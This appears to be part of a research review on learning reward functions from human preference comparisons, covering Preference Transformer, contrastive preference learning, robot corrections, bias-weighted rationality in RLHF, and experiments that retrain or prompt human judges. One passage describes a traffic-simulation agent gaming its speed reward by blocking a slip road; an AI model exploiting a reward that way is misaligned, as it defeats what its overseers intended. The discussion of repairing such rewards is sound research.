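Kim and colleagues compared the clips themselves because they wanted judges who knew the tasks well. They judged between 100 and 1,000 pairs for each data set. They then trained agents on recorded behaviour in three kinds of simulation: a four-legged "ant" in a maze, one- and two-legged robots that hop or walk, and a robot arm that handles objects. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The "sum with memory" lets a step's reward depend on earlier steps but counts all steps equally.

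| Task | Benchmark's own reward | Plain sum | Sum with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer had the highest score of the three learned rewards on nine of the 12 data sets. Its biggest advantage was in the mazes, where the ant's heading matters a great deal. In another test, a hopping robot learned to do two backflips in one jump from 300 comparisons, which an agent with a memoryless reward failed to do. That makes sense, because the reward for a rotation has to depend on how many the robot has already completed.

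These results show that the model trains better agents, but not that it does so by describing human judgement. The model also did well when a computer program supplied the labels by adding up the benchmark's own rewards, which is how the standard model assumes people judge. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the past may help by giving the agent a better-shaped reward. The importance weights may not explain the improvement either, because the "sum with memory" used for comparison had an older type of network as well as equal weights.

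In the two clips that Kim and colleagues plot, the weights jump at events a person would probably notice, such as the ant turning towards the goal or flipping over. But two clips are weak evidence of what the judges attended to. Researchers could test this directly by asking judges to mark the decisive moment and comparing their marks with the weights.

Bewley and Lecue use a less flexible reward so that people can read it. Their method first gives each trajectory an overall score, then divides that score equally among its steps, because the answers don't show which steps were responsible. The reward for a region of the state-action space is the average credit of the steps that fall in it. Suppose a ten-step run with one bump scores 20, and another with four bumps scores 0. Each step gets a credit of 2 in the first run and 0 in the second, so bumps average 0.4 and bare floor averages 1.2.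 Rewards that add up exactly to both scores would be −4 for a bump and about 2.7 for bare floor. Equal credit therefore gets the order right but greatly understates the difference. Importance weights could concentrate the credit on the bumps, but they would make the result much harder for a person to check.

Preference Transformer has not displaced the plain sum. Three years later, Nayak and colleagues still add up separate step scores.

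### Learning a policy directly from regret

The regret model allows for people who think about where an agent is heading, but fitting it takes a lot of computation. Each time the estimate of the reward changes, the learning algorithm has to recompute the best possible future from every state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe how contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by learning a policy directly from the comparisons.

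The method relies on a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. In this setting, the best policy takes an action with a probability that depends on the action's advantage, or negative regret:

advantage(s, a) = α · ln π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and α sets how much variety is worth. The learner can therefore replace every regret in the logistic rule with the logarithm of a probability. With α = 1 and no discounting, the rule becomes

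P(A preferred to B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

where π(A) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in clip A. If those probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.2. If the actions in clip B have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.1, and the rule predicts that people prefer A with probability 0.67. Each time someone does prefer A, training makes A's actions more likely relative to B's. The learner never has to estimate a reward or a state value.

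The delivery study supports the assumption that people look ahead. But the method, like the regret model, doesn't fit people who judge behaviour by its peak and its end. Like a learned advantage, the policy it produces is also tied to one environment.

### Steady decline or peak and drop

People also reveal what they think of a robot when they correct it. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 participants who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could interrupt it at any time.

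Wang compared two accounts of how people value the robot's behaviour before they interrupt. In the steady-decline account, each moment is worse than the one before. In the peak-and-drop account, inspired by the peak-end rule, the behaviour improves up to some moment, then worsens until the person steps in. Both accounts turn a single correction into many comparisons between neighbouring moments. Because the time of the peak is unobserved, the algorithm alternates between estimating it and fitting the values.

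Wang tested the learned values by using them to infer where the robot was supposed to put the object and to predict how soon the person would interrupt. Lower numbers in the table are better, and the error in the inferred goal is a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

| Account | Error in the inferred goal | Error in the predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

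The simpler account did better on both tests, although the confidence intervals for the goal overlap slightly. It may have had an advantage in the timing test, because a value that falls at every step until the correction roughly tracks how many steps remain. The peak-and-drop account was also harder to estimate, since fitting it meant locating a hidden peak.

The peak-end rule describes how people rate an episode once it is over, but these participants were reacting as they watched, so the result doesn't count against the rule. Someone who interrupts after a steady decline could still remember the episode by its peak and end. Every run in the data also ended in a correction, so the comparison can't show how people value behaviour they let continue.

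The correction itself was Wang's most accurate single source of information about the goal. Comparing the corrected path with the robot's planned path at 30 matched points gave an error of 0.07, while comparing only the two paths' average values gave 0.70. A correction may therefore provide detail about individual moments that a choice between whole clips does not. Wang did not use the learned values to control a robot, so it is not yet known whether they would reduce the need for further corrections.

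### Giving less weight to suspect answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the logistic rule but give every answer its own rationality parameter. A language model reads the question, the options and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The parameter is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

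where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05. The learner treats the second answer as little better than a guess. Response-time methods also treat some answers as more informative than others, but they go by speed, not content.

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former student activist, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. Horter and colleagues' method assigns a low β to people who make this mistake and a high β to people who avoid it, even though the question is the same. Lowering β for the whole question would waste the correct answers, which may be especially valuable because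 the question is hard.

The effect on the learned reward can be large. Suppose three out of four people give the wrong answer. With β fixed at 1, the learner scores the wrong answer 1.1 points higher than the right one. If the language model instead sets β to 0.05 for the wrong answers and 0.95 for the right ones, the learner scores the right answer about 2.6 points higher, despite the majority.

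The varying β is better understood as a way of weighting evidence than as a model of how people choose. If the right answer is better by 1 point, the formula gives a probability of 0.72 for choosing it and 0.49 for choosing the wrong one. These probabilities add up to 1.21 instead of 1 because β depends on the choice the formula is supposed to predict.

Horter and colleagues tested the method only on text, with simulated answers. In their main experiment, which covered 29 kinds of bias, the labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model answered 42.4 per cent of the test questions correctly before training, 1.8 per cent after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6 per cent after training with the varying β.

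The improvement depended on how well the detector recognised each bias. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it identified with over 85 per cent accuracy, and by at most 1 point for the four it identified with below 55 per cent accuracy. The method also used some correct answers for setup, including 20 labelled examples of each bias.

Errors would be harder to detect in judgements of clips. Logic alone is enough to identify the wrong answer to the Linda problem, but detecting that a good ending had misled a viewer would require already knowing how good each moment was, which is what the learner is meant to estimate. It would also require deciding whether liking a good ending is a mistake at all.

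Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret what people say they want could be paternalistic. They say they do this only where long-running psychological research has found people's choices to be less rational. That defence is strong for errors of logic but weaker for matters of taste, such as whether the last few seconds of a robot's behaviour should count for more.

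### Three ways to change the judges

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model. Using the delivery task, they taught everyone the payoffs and then tried three interventions: displaying the relevant scores beside the clips, training people to follow a rule, and rewording the question.

In the display experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return and another saw its regret. Nobody told them to use these numbers. In the training experiment, participants learned to calculate a score and practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on the last 12. The researchers also told them what not to base their choices on. The partial return group, for example, was told to ignore how much the van looked likely to score later. Some groups then judged clips from a new task, in which a spaceship crosses a map with different payoffs.

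The last intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows how often each model, without noise, predicted the answers. The numbers of people are for the group that received the intervention and its control group.

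| Intervention | Target model | People | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying scores | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying scores | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then the space map | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
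| Training, then the space map | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the scores had a large effect on both groups, but it requires knowing the true reward, which a learner ordinarily has to infer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the display as a proof of concept. An experimenter could display counts of bumps and units of progress without knowing their weights, but that is a different intervention and would need its own test.

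Training moved people further towards partial return than towards regret, partly because the untrained groups were already closer to regret. On the space map, training in regret had no measurable effect on how well the model fitted. That group found it harder to concentrate (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to calculate the score they had learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue and suggest teaching people to estimate regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

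Changing the question is much easier, but its only significant effect in these groups was to move answers towards partial return. In a further experiment on the map with random tunnels, the researchers compared a question about decision-making with one about which path people would "prefer to start with". They meant the second question to favour a model of how much the van's prospects had improved, but it changed that model's fit very little and instead made people's answers fit the regret model better.

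In the main display, training and rewording experiments, each model best fitted the answers of the group that the researchers had steered towards it. This suggests that the interventions did more than teach people the payoffs better, since that alone should have made a group's answers fit both models better.

The small samples are a bigger concern, because the significance tests treat hundreds of answers as independent although they came from groups of nine or ten people. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed a comprehension quiz or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. In the first training experiment, this removed nine of the 19 people trained in partial return and nine of the 19 in the control group, but only one of the 11 trained in regret. The people who remained in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

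### Cleaner answers and the rewards learned from them

Answers that fit the preference model better usually produced better rewards. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people the scores, learning from their answers with the matching model led to near-optimal driving more often than learning from the control group's answers, at almost every amount of data. Rewording the question on the ordinary map also helped. The researchers judged these differences from graphs and did not test them for significance.

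Training judges to use partial return was an exception. It raised the model's accuracy from 53.7 to 75.5 per cent, but the learned reward often led to poor driving. The data had too few pairs in which one clip ended early at the destination, so they didn't determine the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 50 artificial answers about such pairs improved the results. So training judges to follow a model doesn't make that model identifiable, and the choice of clips still matters.

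The reverse happened on the space map. Training in regret did not make people's answers fit the regret model better, but the reward learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With ten people per group, chance could explain this, or the training may have improved the answers in a way that overall accuracy doesn't capture.

### Whose preference a trained judge expresses

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. They could check the result because they had taught everyone the same payoffs. In ordinary reward learning nobody knows the values, so a researcher can't easily tell whether training people has removed noise from their answers or something they care about.

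Suppose a viewer marks a robot down for stopping at the top of the stairs because they expect it to fall. If the instructions forbid looking ahead, the viewer's answers will fit the partial return model better but no longer reflect the expected fall. The people trained in partial return were reluctant to accept their rule. On the space map, their agreement with it averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 6.6 for people trained in regret.

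Whether this matters depends on what the answers are for. If a delivery company has already decided that only profit counts, teaching judges to apply that standard is like teaching a referee the rules. But if researchers want to find out what people want from a robot in their home, the same training replaces part of the answer with the researchers' own assumption.

Training towards regret seems the safer choice in that case, since people mostly agree with the rule and already lean towards it. But the training takes effort, and it relies on the judge knowing the best available action. It also costs more because it takes longer. Participants in the first training experiment received $7.50, twice as much as those in the rewording experiment, because people without the training finished in about half the time.

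Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking the same people both kinds of question. In the lottery example, answers about outcomes show that winning is better than losing, while answers about decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake. Together they reveal more about the reward than either does alone. Researchers would also not have to choose one rule for the judge, though the learner would need to know which question each answer was for.

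### Changing the clips

Some remedies change only what judges watch. Bewley and Lecue's looped, side-by-side videos are the simplest example, but every participant saw this display, so their study can't show what effect it had. A controlled test could use pairs of robot clips that differ only in whether a bump comes in the middle or in the last second. Some viewers would see each pair once and others would see it on a loop. If looping reduces the influence of the ending, viewers who see the loop should have a weaker preference for the clip with the earlier bump. The bump must not knock the robot off course, because viewers might then have a good reason to care when it happened.

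Another option is to compare complete trajectories that share a start state and an end state. Partial return and regret then agree if outcomes are certain, but the method does not address people's emphasis on the peak or the end. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in their work on repairing reward functions, also point out that a single answer about a long trajectory gives little indication of which steps led to that answer.

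Their method reduces this problem by starting with a hand-written reward and learning only a correction to it. In a traffic simulation, for example, the hand-written reward increases with average speed. An agent can exploit it by blocking the slip road, so that cars on the motorway never have to slow down. The algorithm compares the agent's runs with runs by a more cautious reference policy. Where the hand-written reward matches the judge's preferences, the algorithm is meant to leave it unchanged. Where they differ, it is meant to lower the reward of the rejected run instead of raising that of the preferred one. This should remove the incentive to block the road without the algorithm having to learn the whole reward.

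This approach has worked only with simulated judges, which never get tired. Each round of learning used 361 comparisons in the traffic simulation and 6,241 in a simulation of pandemic policy. People could not easily make that many judgements of complete runs, and they might judge such long runs less consistently than the simulated judges did.

### Asking for reasons

Nayak and colleagues did collect answers from people, who compared pairs of clips of an off-road robot. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, and people could choose one or more reasons for each preference, such as a safe distance from obstacles, a shorter path or smoother movement. The network predicts these reasons as well as the choice. Both predictions use the same internal description of the steps, so learning to predict the reasons should help that description capture what mattered to the judge.

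To see how much the reasons contributed, the researchers trained rewards with and without them. They also tried a penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. They added each learned reward to the task's own reward at one of two strengths, and three people compared the resulting robots' paths without knowing which was which. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal and how often the three raters preferred its path, on average.

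| Training | Success, weaker setting | Preferred, weaker setting | Success, stronger setting | Preferred, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| With the penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a good deal when the learner otherwise had only preferences, but the penalty worked at least as well and required no extra questions. Adding reasons to the penalty made little difference to the ratings. With only 350 comparisons, much of the benefit may have come from keeping the learned reward from becoming too extreme, which either reasons or the penalty could do.

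The reasons might also be unreliable. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, some people justified choices they had never made by citing details of the reply they had rejected. A viewer who liked how a clip ended might say they chose it for its smooth path. Each reason also applies to the whole clip, so it can help the learner weigh smoothness against distance, but we can't tell from it whether the viewer added up the smoothness of every step or remembered one graceful turn. Asking viewers to mark the moment that decided their choice would address that question more directly.
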